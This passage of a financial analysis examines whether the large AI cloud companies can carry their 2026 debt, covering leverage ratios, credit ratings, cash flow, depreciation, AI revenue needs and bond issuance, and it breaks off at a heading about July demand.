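In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that building more data centers would require financial "innovation", with the government providing a "backstop" or "guarantee". Politicians and critics of the industry asked why taxpayers should take on private companies' risk. Friar and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said they weren't seeking federal guarantees for OpenAI's data centers, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Altman still thought a government-funded "strategic national reserve of computing power" would make sense.

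Suppose a data center company borrows $10 billion at 10% interest. With a federal guarantee it might pay 5%, close to the government's own rate, and save $500 million a year. If the company then fails and its buildings and chips sell for $4 billion, taxpayers lose the other $6 billion instead of lenders. If it succeeds, its shareholders keep the profits. The government could charge a fee for the guarantee, but a fee that fully covered the risk would take back most of the savings. If the government instead bought computers for a public computing reserve, taxpayers would at least own them.

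A guarantee would protect pension funds and insurers from losses, which might prevent the tightening of credit that Zandi fears. But it would also remove lenders' reason to be careful. The companies could then borrow more for projects that might fail, and investors would again treat risky debt as safe, the mistake Furman blames for the 2008 financial crisis.

Friar's retraction doesn't rule out a rescue, since governments often decide on one only after a crisis has begun. Lenders who expected a rescue would accept low interest rates even without a written promise. They are demanding 15% from CoreWeave, which suggests they don't expect a rescue for the weaker companies.

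## The view that strong balance sheets make the debt safe

In January 2026, some bond managers and bank analysts thought that people warning about AI debt gave too little weight to who was borrowing. John Lloyd, global head of multi-sector credit at the fund manager Janus Henderson, said that companies such as Alphabet and Meta could borrow much more without becoming weak borrowers. He thought an AI bust would hurt their shareholders, but that "their credit would likely still be very solid", City AM reported.

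Lloyd's argument relies on the rule that companies pay creditors before shareholders, and on four of the five hyperscalers owing little compared with what they earn, so it doesn't require AI to make money.

### Why shareholders lose first

A company owes its bondholders interest on fixed dates, but it can stop dividends and share buybacks whenever it likes. If profits fall, it can use that money for interest instead. It can also postpone new data centers or sell new shares, which dilutes its existing shareholders. Creditors go unpaid only if all of this fails, and even then they have first claim on whatever the company still owns.

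Suppose a company has EBITDA of $100 billion and capex of $70 billion a year, and $50 billion of debt at 5% interest. The table shows its finances for a year in which EBITDA falls by half, ignoring taxes.

| | Normal year | EBITDA halves, capex unchanged | EBITDA halves, capex cut to $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Interest | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
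| Capex | $70 billion | $70 billion | $40 billion |
| Left for shareholders | $27.5 billion | nothing | $7.5 billion |
| New borrowing | none | $22.5 billion | none |
| Leverage ratio at year-end | 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.0 |

If the company cuts capex, its leverage ratio rises from 0.5 to 1, and its EBITDA is still 20 times its interest bill. But if investors value the whole company at 15 times EBITDA before and after, shareholders lose 52%, as the value of their shares falls from $1,450 billion to $700 billion. A company that started with a leverage ratio of 3 would end up at 6, which is more typical of junk-rated borrowers.

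The result depends heavily on the cut in capex. Without the cut, the company would have to borrow $22.5 billion in the first year even if it paid shareholders nothing, and after four such years its leverage ratio would be about 2.9.

Shareholders bore some of the cost of the AI boom in 2026. Donahue, Lloyd and Talaga wrote in *Après-moi, le déluge* (2026) that many hyperscalers were moving from share buybacks to share sales, the largest of which was Alphabet's in June. Oracle also sold shares to reduce its borrowing because of concerns about its balance sheet, according to M&G's *Tech issues* (2026). Both sales raised money from shareholders, who take losses before bondholders do.

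### Debt, earnings and credit ratings

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the Barron's article that advised readers to avoid the bonds. Vanjani reported that Microsoft's debt was 0.22 times its EBITDA, so it could in theory repay everything with less than three months of earnings, while Oracle would need more than four years. As a simple stress test, the table below also shows how far each company's EBITDA would have to fall to raise its leverage ratio to 3 if its debt stayed the same.

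| Company | Leverage ratio, January 2026 | Fall in EBITDA needed to reach 3 | S&P rating | Moody's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.22 | 93% | AAA | Aaa |
| Alphabet | 0.49 | 84% | AA+ | Aa2 |
| Amazon | 0.56 | 81% | AA | A1 |
| Meta | 0.57 | 81% | AA- | Aa3 |
| Oracle | 4.1 | already above 3 | BBB- | Baa2 |
| Investment-grade average | just under 3 | | | |

The Moody's ratings are from its February 2026 report, *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*. The S&P ratings are from The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*, published in mid-2026, except Oracle's, which S&P lowered in July.

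The agencies disagree most about Amazon. Moody's rates it A1, which is equivalent to A+ at S&P and two steps below S&P's rating of AA. Fitch, the third large agency, is in between at AA-, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?*. Even A1 is five steps above the lowest investment-grade rating, and Moody's had a positive outlook on Amazon in February, meaning an upgrade was more likely than a downgrade.

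Until late 2025 the companies' debts were also shrinking relative to their cash flow. Fortune (2025) reports a Bank of America estimate that the five hyperscalers' debt would rise from $356 billion in 2023 to $433 billion in 2025, while their annual operating cash flow would grow from $378 billion to $577 billion. Debt would therefore fall from 0.94 to 0.75 times cash flow.

Persson, of the fund manager Nuveen, covered technology bonds during the dot-com era and recalls that most of the borrowers were "basically startup companies". Many had no free cash flow, and some had no revenue. Even wasting a large amount of capital would not threaten the solvency of companies like Alphabet or Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Persson's description fits the internet startups better than it fits WorldCom, but WorldCom had far more debt relative to its earnings than these four companies do.

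### Does the borrowing improve the bond market?

JPMorgan strategist Nathaniel Rosenbaum called the new bonds "a net positive" for the credit quality of the market as a whole, according to NeoFeed. An index fund that buys Microsoft's bonds lends to safer borrowers on average, as long as Microsoft keeps its rating.

The improvement in the index's average rating is likely to be small. Suppose the average bond in the index is rated about A- and the four stronger hyperscalers average AA, which is four steps higher. Under Apollo's forecast, those four companies' combined weight would rise from 2.0% to 5.6% by 2030. Multiplying that increase of 3.6 percentage points by the four-step difference gives an improvement of about a seventh of one step. The gain is fairly robust, since rating agencies would have to downgrade all four companies by two to three steps to cancel it.

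However, Rosenbaum's argument doesn't address Apollo's main worry, because a bond portfolio can have a better average rating and still depend more on a single industry.

### Last year's earnings and next year's debt

Critics object that a leverage ratio is based on past earnings, so it can look healthy while a company's finances are changing fast. In November 2025, Alphabet was spending 56% of its cash flow on capex, the lowest share among the major hyperscalers, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Axios' *How to pick out the good kind of tech debt*. By July 2026, Alphabet had reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public in 2004.

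Meta's ratio could rise even faster. S&P expects it to go from about 0.1 in 2025 to more than 1 as early as 2027, mostly because of leases (Estrada, 2026, *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending*). The 2025 figure is lower than the 0.57 in Barron's, probably because S&P subtracts cash from debt.

S&P's limit for Meta's AA- rating is a ratio of 1, so at the end of October the agency changed its outlook on the company to negative. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) explains that this means S&P may downgrade Meta within two years. A one-step cut would still leave the company well inside investment grade. The forecast is therefore a much bigger concern for Meta's rating than for its ability to repay.

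Credit ratings, unlike leverage ratios, are meant to look ahead, but S&P's depend on an assumption about AI. The agency complained that the six largest hyperscalers, among which it counts SpaceX, don't quantify their returns on AI investment. *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026) reports that S&P therefore assumes the investments will succeed. *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (S&P Global Ratings, 2026) adds that the agency's models generally assume revenue growth will accelerate and capex growth will slow in 2028.

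This weakens the ratings as evidence for Lloyd's claim, which is about what happens if AI fails. The January leverage ratios are better evidence because they are based on money the companies had already earned, mostly from older businesses.

The ratios also omit leases. Vanjani found that including lease commitments raised only Amazon's ratio above 1, while Oracle's was already far above 1. That calculation probably covered only leases that had already begun. Moody's counted another $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun, equal to 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt at the end of 2025. Moody's will add these leases to debt as they begin, but the total added will be somewhat less than $662 billion because future payments are discounted to their present value.

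Optimists accept much of this. M&G likes the companies' low debt but worries when borrowers disguise their liabilities. Moody's analysts wrote in July that credit measures were "still very strong for most of these companies" but that their balance sheets were changing materially, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*. In early December, Moody's still thought most of the tech giants could carry more debt, as 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026) reports.

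These measures are less useful for very long bonds. Motorola was a dominant technology company with an investment-grade rating when it sold a 100-year bond in 1997. M&G points out that Motorola's main business later collapsed and the company split up. The bonds never defaulted, which supports the optimists, but investors ended up lending to a very different company from the one they had chosen. Alphabet sold £1 billion of 100-year bonds in February 2026 and received orders for almost ten times that amount.

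### Can the companies stop spending?

The optimists' case depends on the companies cutting capex if AI disappoints, and competition could make that difficult. *Mega-issuance and the AI arms race* (Ware, Donahue and Talaga, 2025) describes companies that see AI as both an opportunity and a threat, because whoever builds the best AI could dominate for years. The first company to cut its spending might save money but lose its place in the industry.

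Some of the future spending is also hard to cancel. By mid-2026 the five companies had committed to spend about $2.8 trillion, most of which Moody's did not count in their $770 billion of adjusted debt. Moody's had warned in February that leases reduce a company's flexibility if conditions change quickly, because it can't sell or borrow against a data center it rents.

A sudden collapse in demand for AI might make spending cuts easier, since every company would have the same reason to stop building. Creditors have more to fear from a long period in which AI earns too little to pay for the data centers but enough to keep companies building them. S&P's forecast for Meta somewhat resembles this. S&P expects Meta's capex to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to $252 billion in 2028, with negative free cash flow in all three years, and doubts that Meta can earn money from AI as easily as rivals that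 rent out computing power.

Lloyd could therefore be right about a crash and still underestimate the danger of a slow disappointment. Lloyd's colleagues at Janus Henderson discuss the race mainly as a reason to expect more bond sales, and say little about how it would affect a company whose earnings were falling. This is the objection to the optimists' case that they have answered least. But as the earlier example shows, a company that began with a leverage ratio of 0.5 would have several years to change course.

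### Safe borrowers can still have falling bonds

The optimists accept that a company's bonds can lose value even if the company is safe from default. Ratings don't measure the risk of price swings, as the legal notice in Moody's report says. Guy LeBas of Janney Capital Management told Axios that the risks of lending to the strongest hyperscalers were "pretty modest". But he found investment-grade technology bonds a little more concerning than private credit, partly because private credit pays investors better for the risk.

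Lloyd was also cautious, writing with Fish and Kerschner in February 2026 that the hyperscalers' borrowing could put pressure on investment-grade spreads (*Investing in the AI mega-theme*, 2026). By July, Donahue and colleagues had evidence of this pressure. Spreads on BBB technology and industrial bonds were both around 100 basis points in November 2025. By the end of June, technology spreads had widened by about 10 basis points and industrial spreads had narrowed by about 10. At a duration of 8, that difference would lower the price of the technology bonds by about 1.6% relative to the industrial bonds. BBB bonds are rated much lower than Alphabet's or Microsoft's, so the comparison is more relevant to Oracle than to the other four companies.

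In *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?*, Jackson and Liu (2026), analysts at JPMorgan's fund management arm, did not expect a credit crisis and ranked the hyperscalers' balance sheets among the strongest in the index. They still expected the supply of AI bonds to keep technology spreads from narrowing much.

The optimists differ little from Barron's on credit quality, since both considered default unlikely. They differ more on whether to buy when spreads widen. J.P. Morgan Asset Management argued in late 2025 that temporary widening was a chance to add bonds from high-quality companies, and M&G liked being able to earn more from strong borrowers than from some weaker ones. But Snowden of Artemis expected AI bonds to keep lagging the market.

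## Can the companies' earnings carry the debt?

The optimists point out that most of the hyperscalers owed little in January 2026 compared with what they earned. By the autumn both their debts and their earnings were much larger. In their latest results, all of the five except Microsoft spent more on capex than their whole business brought in.

### Cash flow in the latest quarter

| Company | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow |
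|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $42.4 billion | $77.3 billion | about −$35 billion |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Oracle | $23.1 billion | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | more than its cash capex | $45.2 billion | positive |

All the rows except Oracle's are for the quarter to September 2026. The Amazon and Oracle figures come from Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (2026), and Alphabet's from Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives Meta's capex and free cash flow, from which the table's operating cash flow is calculated. Microsoft's capex is from a Chinese financial news report, 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). That figure includes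 equipment on finance leases, which a company pays for over several years, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The $42.4 billion in Amazon's row is its operating cash flow for one quarter. By coincidence, Amazon (2026) reports negative free cash flow of the same amount over twelve months. The quarterly figure is plausible because operating cash flow for those twelve months was $168.3 billion, an average of $42.1 billion a quarter. Twelve-month free cash flow was −$7.6 billion in June, according to Amazon (2026), and fell by another $34.8 billion by September. A shortfall of about $35 billion in the new quarter would produce that fall if the quarter it replaced was close to break-even. The exact shortfall depends on how one counts capex. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, puts capex at $75.9 billion, probably after subtracting equipment sales and incentives, which would make the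 quarter's free cash flow −$33.5 billion.

Alphabet's negative free cash flow is partly due to timing. Its operating income rose 30% from a year earlier while its operating cash flow fell 13%, mainly because $17.4 billion went into items such as unpaid customer bills and inventory. Alphabet has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Without the $17.4 billion, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. But Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for 2026, and its operating cash flow would not cover that even at the adjusted level of about $60 billion. It raised $41.1 billion from new bonds and shares in the September quarter, more than four times its shortfall, so it seems to be raising money in advance.

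Moltzen doesn't give a period for Oracle's figures. The capital spending looks too low for a full year, since Oracle had planned $50 billion for fiscal 2026. If the figures cover one quarter, the operating cash flow is surprisingly high for a company of Oracle's size, possibly because customers paid for some services in advance.

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $1.39 on capex for every dollar of operating cash flow. *Monitoring the AI Trade* (Slok, Shah and Galwankar, 2026) puts the figure for all five companies at about 80 cents in March 2026. Microsoft kept its free cash flow positive, and The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) reports that the financial gap between the biggest AI spenders is widening.

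The gap will probably grow in 2027. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and "significantly" more in 2027, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and more than $300 billion in 2027, according to *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

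### Debt has grown about as fast as earnings

Matt Brill of Invesco, whose funds may own these companies' bonds, thinks the amounts borrowed make the companies look weaker than they are. He calculates that the hyperscalers' debt rose by $365 billion between the end of 2024 and November 2026, while their yearly EBITDA rose by $323 billion. That is $1.13 of new debt for each extra dollar of yearly EBITDA. Borrowing at that rate moves a company's ratio of debt to EBITDA towards 1.13, which would raise the ratio for a company that started at 0.5 but greatly improve Oracle's.

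Bank of America's estimates for 2023 and 2025 suggest that the five companies owed about $400 billion at the end of 2024, and their EBITDA was probably near $500 billion. Brill's increases would bring their debt to $765 billion and their EBITDA to $823 billion, raising the group's leverage ratio from 0.80 to 0.93. That is still less than a third of the investment-grade average.

The companies can also afford the interest, even at the higher rates of late 2026. Moltzen reports that Microsoft's new bonds due in 2046 pay 6.15%, Meta's 7.35% and Oracle's 8.65%. If the companies paid 7% on all $765 billion, their interest would be about $54 billion a year, or roughly one-fifteenth of EBITDA. They pay less than that because many of their older bonds have much lower coupons.

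### Why EBITDA flatters a company that buys chips

Because EBITDA leaves out depreciation, two borrowers can have the same leverage ratio and still differ greatly. Suppose one company borrows $60 billion for chips that last five years, and another borrows the same amount for a building that lasts 40 years. Each investment brings in $20 billion a year before depreciation.

| | Chips | Building |
|---|---|---|
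| Debt | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| EBITDA | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Leverage ratio | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Yearly depreciation | $12 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Left after depreciation | $8 billion | $18.5 billion |
| Debt divided by what is left | 7.5 | 3.2 |

The company that bought chips must spend another $60 billion after five years or lose its $20 billion of income. A company can also raise its EBITDA just by buying servers it used to rent, because EBITDA is calculated after rent but before depreciation.

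Even in profits after depreciation, only a small part of the recent spending has been deducted. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the September quarter, up 49% from a year earlier but only 16% of its capex. Depreciation will keep rising for years as new equipment goes into service, even if Alphabet stops increasing its spending.

For now, though, profits are also growing quickly after depreciation, so Brill's EBITDA figures are not just the result of leaving it out. Excluding a $9.9 billion charge for Meta's settlement of lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had combined operating income of about $137 billion in the September quarter, 28% more than a year earlier. With the charge, the increase was 19%.

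### What if earnings grow half as fast?

Brill projects that the hyperscalers' EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029. He expects their combined free cash flow to fall to a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and to be positive again by 2029. Analysts were more optimistic in July. Their average forecasts, which left out Oracle, had free cash flow "surging" by 2028, according to Slok and colleagues.

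A simple model comes close to Brill's projection. EBITDA and debt each start at $800 billion in 2026, and 85% of EBITDA becomes operating cash flow, with most of the rest going to taxes and interest. Capex follows the July 2026 forecasts of $1.08 trillion in 2027, $1.19 trillion in 2028 and $1.15 trillion in 2029. In the model, the companies borrow to cover any shortfall and use any surplus to repay debt. It leaves out dividends, share sales and the extra interest on new debt.

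| Yearly EBITDA growth | Free cash flow, 2027 | Free cash flow, 2028 | Free cash flow, 2029 | Debt at end of 2029 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$200 billion | −$40 billion | $340 billion | $0.7 trillion | 0.4 |
| 15% | −$300 billion | −$290 billion | −$120 billion | $1.5 trillion | 1.2 |
| 0% | −$400 billion | −$510 billion | −$470 billion | $2.2 trillion | 2.7 |

With growth of 15%, free cash flow is still negative in 2029 and debt nearly doubles, but the leverage ratio stays low by the standards of other companies. Finding buyers for the bonds would be harder than carrying the debt. The companies would have to borrow about $700 billion in three years, well above the $510 billion that Amanda Lynam of Goldman Sachs thought they could add before each had as many bonds in the index as the largest banks. So slower growth would hurt the owners of existing bonds, as Barron's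 feared, long before it threatened repayment.

The case with no growth is extreme, because managers would probably cut capex well before 2029. It is useful mainly as another example of how EBITDA can mislead. If 60% of capex goes on equipment that lasts five or six years and the rest goes on assets that last 20, depreciation on purchases made since the start of 2026 would be about $470 billion in 2029. Subtracting that from the companies' $800 billion of EBITDA would leave $330 billion. Interest at 7% would equal nearly half of that remainder, even though a leverage ratio of 2.7 looks ordinary for an investment-grade company.

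Brill's projected 30% growth would roughly continue the pace of the previous two years, but Epoch AI found that operating cash flow had grown only 23% a year since 2023. The latest results are mixed, with Amazon's operating cash flow up 29% over twelve months but Alphabet's up only 13% in the first nine months of 2026. Growth could therefore realistically come in at only 15%. Both companies have also repeatedly raised their spending plans, and higher capex would delay the return to positive free cash flow even if earnings met Brill's projection.

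### How much AI revenue would justify the spending?

In their January outlook, Cortese and colleagues at Apollo estimated that AI applications would need to bring in at least $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion a year by 2030 to support more than $5 trillion of spending on data centers. They estimated that these applications brought in $40 billion to $60 billion in 2025. Revenue would have to roughly double every year for five years to reach the 2030 level.

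Apollo based the estimate on its own scenarios and published little of the calculation, but the size is plausible. If $3 trillion of the $5 trillion buys equipment that lasts five or six years and $2 trillion buys assets that last 20 years, depreciation comes to about $650 billion a year. A 10% return for investors adds $500 billion. The remaining $350 billion to $850 billion would have to pay for electricity and staff, as well as the costs and profits of the companies that make the applications.

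Few businesses spend close to that much on AI yet. In June 2026 the top 10% of companies spent $611 a month per employee, while the median company spent $11, according to Slok and colleagues' charts of data from the payments company Ramp. Apollo's lower target of $1.5 trillion equals about $780 a month for each of the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs. Consumers and foreign companies would pay part of it, but a typical business would still have to spend many times what it does now.

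But revenue is growing fast. Apollo's path requires about $100 billion of application revenue in 2026, and OpenAI alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $40 billion a year by August. The cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, also grew quickly in the September quarter.

| Cloud business | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% |
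| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |

The Azure figure is from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) and the Google figure is from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Together the three businesses were taking in about $440 billion a year, some $157 billion more than a year earlier. Adding this to application revenue would count some of the same money twice, because when a customer pays OpenAI and OpenAI uses the money to rent servers, both OpenAI and the cloud company record revenue. Much cloud revenue is also unrelated to AI.

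Profits are a better test of whether the spending pays. AWS and Google Cloud earned $28.9 billion of operating income in the quarter, $13.9 billion more than a year earlier. Annualized, that increase is about 15% of the roughly $370 billion that Amazon and Alphabet spent on capex over twelve months. This would be a good return on money borrowed at 6% or 7%. But it is a very rough measure, because equipment bought in earlier years produced some of the extra profit, and some of the new equipment isn't running yet, so its depreciation hasn't started.

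Apollo's target may be too high for Alphabet and Meta in particular, because they also use AI to improve search results and advertising, and the money this brings in counts as advertising revenue rather than AI revenue. Cortese and colleagues argue that some AI revenue will replace spending on existing software, which could make the target too low. If a business cancels $100 of Microsoft software to buy $100 of Microsoft's AI services, AI revenue rises but Microsoft has no more money to repay its lenders.

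The target also matters much more to shareholders than to lenders. Investors who paid for $5 trillion of data centers need about Apollo's $1.5 trillion to earn a reasonable return. The five hyperscalers' bondholders are owed at most about $54 billion a year in interest on the current debt, and eventually their principal. Most of them could still be paid in full even if AI revenue fell far short of the target.

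### How far does demand depend on a few AI laboratories?

Signed contracts seem to offer some reassurance about future revenue. A company's backlog is the value of services that customers have agreed to buy but have not yet received. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion in September 2026, according to 鲍, and Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion. AWS's backlog equals about three years of revenue at its current rate.

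The value of these contracts depends on whether the customers can pay, and AI laboratories are among the most important customers. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, named them as a source of "extraordinary demand", along with financial firms and other businesses. OpenAI has committed to paying Oracle alone more each year than it now takes in as revenue, so it can pay only if it grows quickly or keeps raising money. Some hyperscalers also buy from one another. Amazon's list of new cloud agreements in the autumn included Meta and Oracle as well as OpenAI. If AI spending fell, several of these customers would have less money at the same time.

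Amazon and Alphabet also own large stakes in Anthropic, which rents computing power from both. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from Anthropic. 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026) reports that Alphabet gained $99.0 billion that quarter on stakes in companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX, then lost $8.7 billion in the next. These gains don't count as EBITDA and provide no cash unless the companies sell the shares. Selling the stakes could help repay debt, but if demand for AI fell and the companies needed the money, the stakes would probably lose much of their value too.

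There is also evidence of demand beyond the AI laboratories. Amazon reported that the largest American companies were spending nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers were using them almost as soon as they were installed. The $157 billion rise in cloud revenue is nearly four times OpenAI's total revenue, but this doesn't establish how much of the rise came from the laboratories, because they also spend investors' money. Full data centers show that customers want computing power now, but those paying with investors' money may not be able to keep paying if their own sales disappoint.

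### Forty-year bonds and five-year chips

Microsoft now spends about 75% of its capex on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. Some of its latest bonds don't mature until 2046, and by then it will have replaced those chips at least three times. The mismatch between the chips' life and the bond's term is even larger for a 40-year bond.

A long bond can make a bad investment look affordable. If a company borrows $10 billion to buy chips that last five years and bring in $2 billion a year after running costs, the chips earn back only their purchase price, and the company loses all the interest it pays.

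- With a five-year loan at 7%, repaid in equal yearly installments, the company owes $2.44 billion a year. It has to find $440 million a year from its other businesses, so the loss is obvious from the start, but after five years it has no debt.
- With a 40-year bond at 7%, the company owes only $700 million a year and seems to have $1.3 billion to spare. After five years it has collected $6.5 billion of spare cash, but the chips are worthless and it still owes $10 billion.

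If the company has spent the spare cash on dividends or more chips, the bondholders depend entirely on what it earns later. Brill reports that lenders have started to ask for faster repayment of principal, extra collateral and finished data centers instead of ones under construction. Such terms are common in loans for a single project, whereas an ordinary hyperscaler bond usually repays all its principal at maturity.

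The same mismatch protects the company, because it has little debt to replace in any one year. Moltzen lists about $15 billion of the hyperscalers' bonds maturing in 2027, less than 2% of their yearly EBITDA. Replacing all of them at 7% would cost less than $1 billion a year in extra interest. A company that had paid for its chips with five-year bonds would have far more to repay soon, possibly in the middle of an AI bust. Long bonds make a default in the next few years less likely, but they leave investors exposed to whatever happens to the company after that.

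Heavy spending on chips also has one advantage for lenders. A company can stop ordering chips faster than it can abandon a half-finished building, and the chips it already owns will keep earning money for a few years if customers still want them. If a hyperscaler stopped expanding, its free cash flow would rise almost at once, and it could use the money to pay off the bonds that mature first. But it could also spend the money on share buybacks instead, which is a risk for holders of its 40-year bonds.

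## Has the bond market absorbed the borrowing of 2026?

The hyperscalers' earnings could support much more debt than the companies had in January 2026, but borrowing more also depended on investors buying their bonds. The companies sold more bonds in 2026 than Bank of America and Goldman Sachs had forecast, and each of their large dollar-denominated sales attracted enough buyers. But investors demanded higher returns as the year went on, and by early November the average spread on AI bonds was nearly twice that on other investment-grade bonds.

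### Did the borrowing pass the forecasts?

Goldman Sachs counted $296 billion of hyperscaler debt by November 5, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). The bank had forecast $250 billion for the whole year. In September it expected borrowing of $420 billion in 2027, 60% above its estimate for 2026, Reuters reported. So its 2026 estimate was still only about $260 billion.

Brill lists $158 billion of dollar bonds and about $71 billion in foreign currencies from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Adding the $67 billion that Goldman's analysts counted since late October from Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and others gives $296 billion, the same as Goldman's total. The exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that Brill's figures stop before late October. That would explain why his article, published on November 30, says that Microsoft had not issued debt in 2026, although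 it had sold $25 billion of bonds a month earlier.

Bank of America's January forecast of about $140 billion a year was less accurate. The five companies had sold $182 billion of bonds in the US market by October 30 (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*). Meta's sale on November 3 raised the total to at least $197 billion, 41% more than the forecast. But the bank had also said the figure might exceed $300 billion.

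Morgan Stanley's forecast of about $400 billion is harder to judge because it includes "adjacent sectors". Nvidia and SpaceX sold $25 billion each, which brings the total to about $247 billion. Other chipmakers, data center developers and similar companies would have had to sell more than $150 billion for the total to reach the forecast.

| Forecaster | Borrowers counted | Forecast for 2026 | Closest count |
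|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Five hyperscalers | about $140 billion | at least $197 billion in dollar bonds by November 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | $250 billion | $296 billion by November 5 |
| Morgan Stanley | Hyperscalers and adjacent sectors, US investment-grade market | about $400 billion | about $247 billion from the five, Nvidia and SpaceX by November 3 |

### How five companies could raise $302 billion by July

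Axios reported that the five hyperscalers had raised nearly $302 billion by July 22, more than Goldman counted by November. The Axios figure, from S&P Global Market Intelligence, includes new shares as well as debt. Without the roughly $85 billion of equity that Alphabet raised in June, the total is about $217 billion. *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026) puts hyperscalers' bond sales at about $194 billion in the first seven months of the year. Oracle's share sales may explain much of the remaining difference of roughly $23 billion.

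Dina writes that the $194 billion was up nearly 80% "on a year earlier". Dina is probably comparing it with all of 2025, since $194 billion is 80% more than Dealogic's full-year total of $108 billion. The companies had sold only a small part of that $108 billion by July 2025, because their largest sales came in the autumn.

*The AI buildout comes to the bond market* (Kresnak and Baynes, 2026) gives a third, much lower total for the same period, $132 billion to July 31, because it includes only US issuance. Five bond sales in dollars make up the whole amount: $37 billion and $25 billion from Amazon, $25 billion each from Meta and Oracle, and $20 billion from Alphabet. The article says the total includes an offering of roughly $53 billion and a 100-year bond. But the $53 billion seems to combine Amazon's dollar and euro sales in March, and the 100-year bond was in sterling, so neither belongs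 in a US total.

Goldman's $489 billion is the broadest count in the Axios article, covering AI-related bonds and loans worldwide from any company. It had already passed the bank's estimate of $322 billion for all of 2025.

### The year's main sales

| Company | Date in 2026 | Dollar bonds sold | Investors' orders | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | First half | $25 billion | more than $115 billion | above 4.6 |
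| Alphabet | First half | $20 billion | | |
| Amazon | March 10 | $37 billion | about $118 billion | 3.2 |
| Meta | April | $25 billion | $96 billion | 3.8 |
| Amazon | Early July | $25 billion | about $63 billion | 2.5 |
| Alphabet | August 6 | $25 billion | about $115 billion | 4.6 |
| Microsoft | October 29 | $25 billion | more than $100 billion | above 4 |
| Meta | November 3 | $15 billion | $58 billion | 3.9 |

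Ten of the 21 largest corporate bond sales in history took place in the first ten months of 2026, according to Atkins, though not all ten were by AI companies.

Alphabet's £1 billion sale of 100-year bonds in February had a far higher cover ratio than any sale in the table. But pension funds and insurers that want very long sterling bonds have few to choose from, so their demand was a poor guide to the market's demand for $25 billion of ordinary bonds.

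Amazon sold €14.5 billion of euro bonds in the same week as its record dollar sale in March, then returned in July with a "surprise" $25 billion sale. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amazon had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds to find buyers in July. That extra yield is worth roughly 3% of the price of a 40-year bond. Bank of America's analysts wrote that "investors are pushing back."

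Part of the problem was that the borrowing surprised investors. Nick Elfner, co-head of research at Breckinridge Capital Advisors, told Reuters that investors can plan for large borrowing programs if managers give clear guidance. An unexpected sale only months after the last one makes investors ask for more compensation next time, in case another follows. Alphabet gave such guidance in August, when it told investors it planned to sell dollar bonds twice a year.

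After Alphabet's August sale, no highly rated hyperscaler sold investment-grade bonds for 12 weeks, according to 张, in *微软时隔逾九年重返美国高评级债市，拟筹资至少250亿美元，盘前涨幅收窄至1.3%*. Microsoft then made its first US investment-grade sale since 2017. Its free cash flow was still positive, so it had less need to borrow than the others. Azhar (2026), in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*, reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had told investors the day before that the company would seek outside funding when the terms were attractive. Investors ordered more than four times the amount on offer, according to Söderlund (2026), in *Storslam för Microsoft*.

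### Did demand collapse in July?

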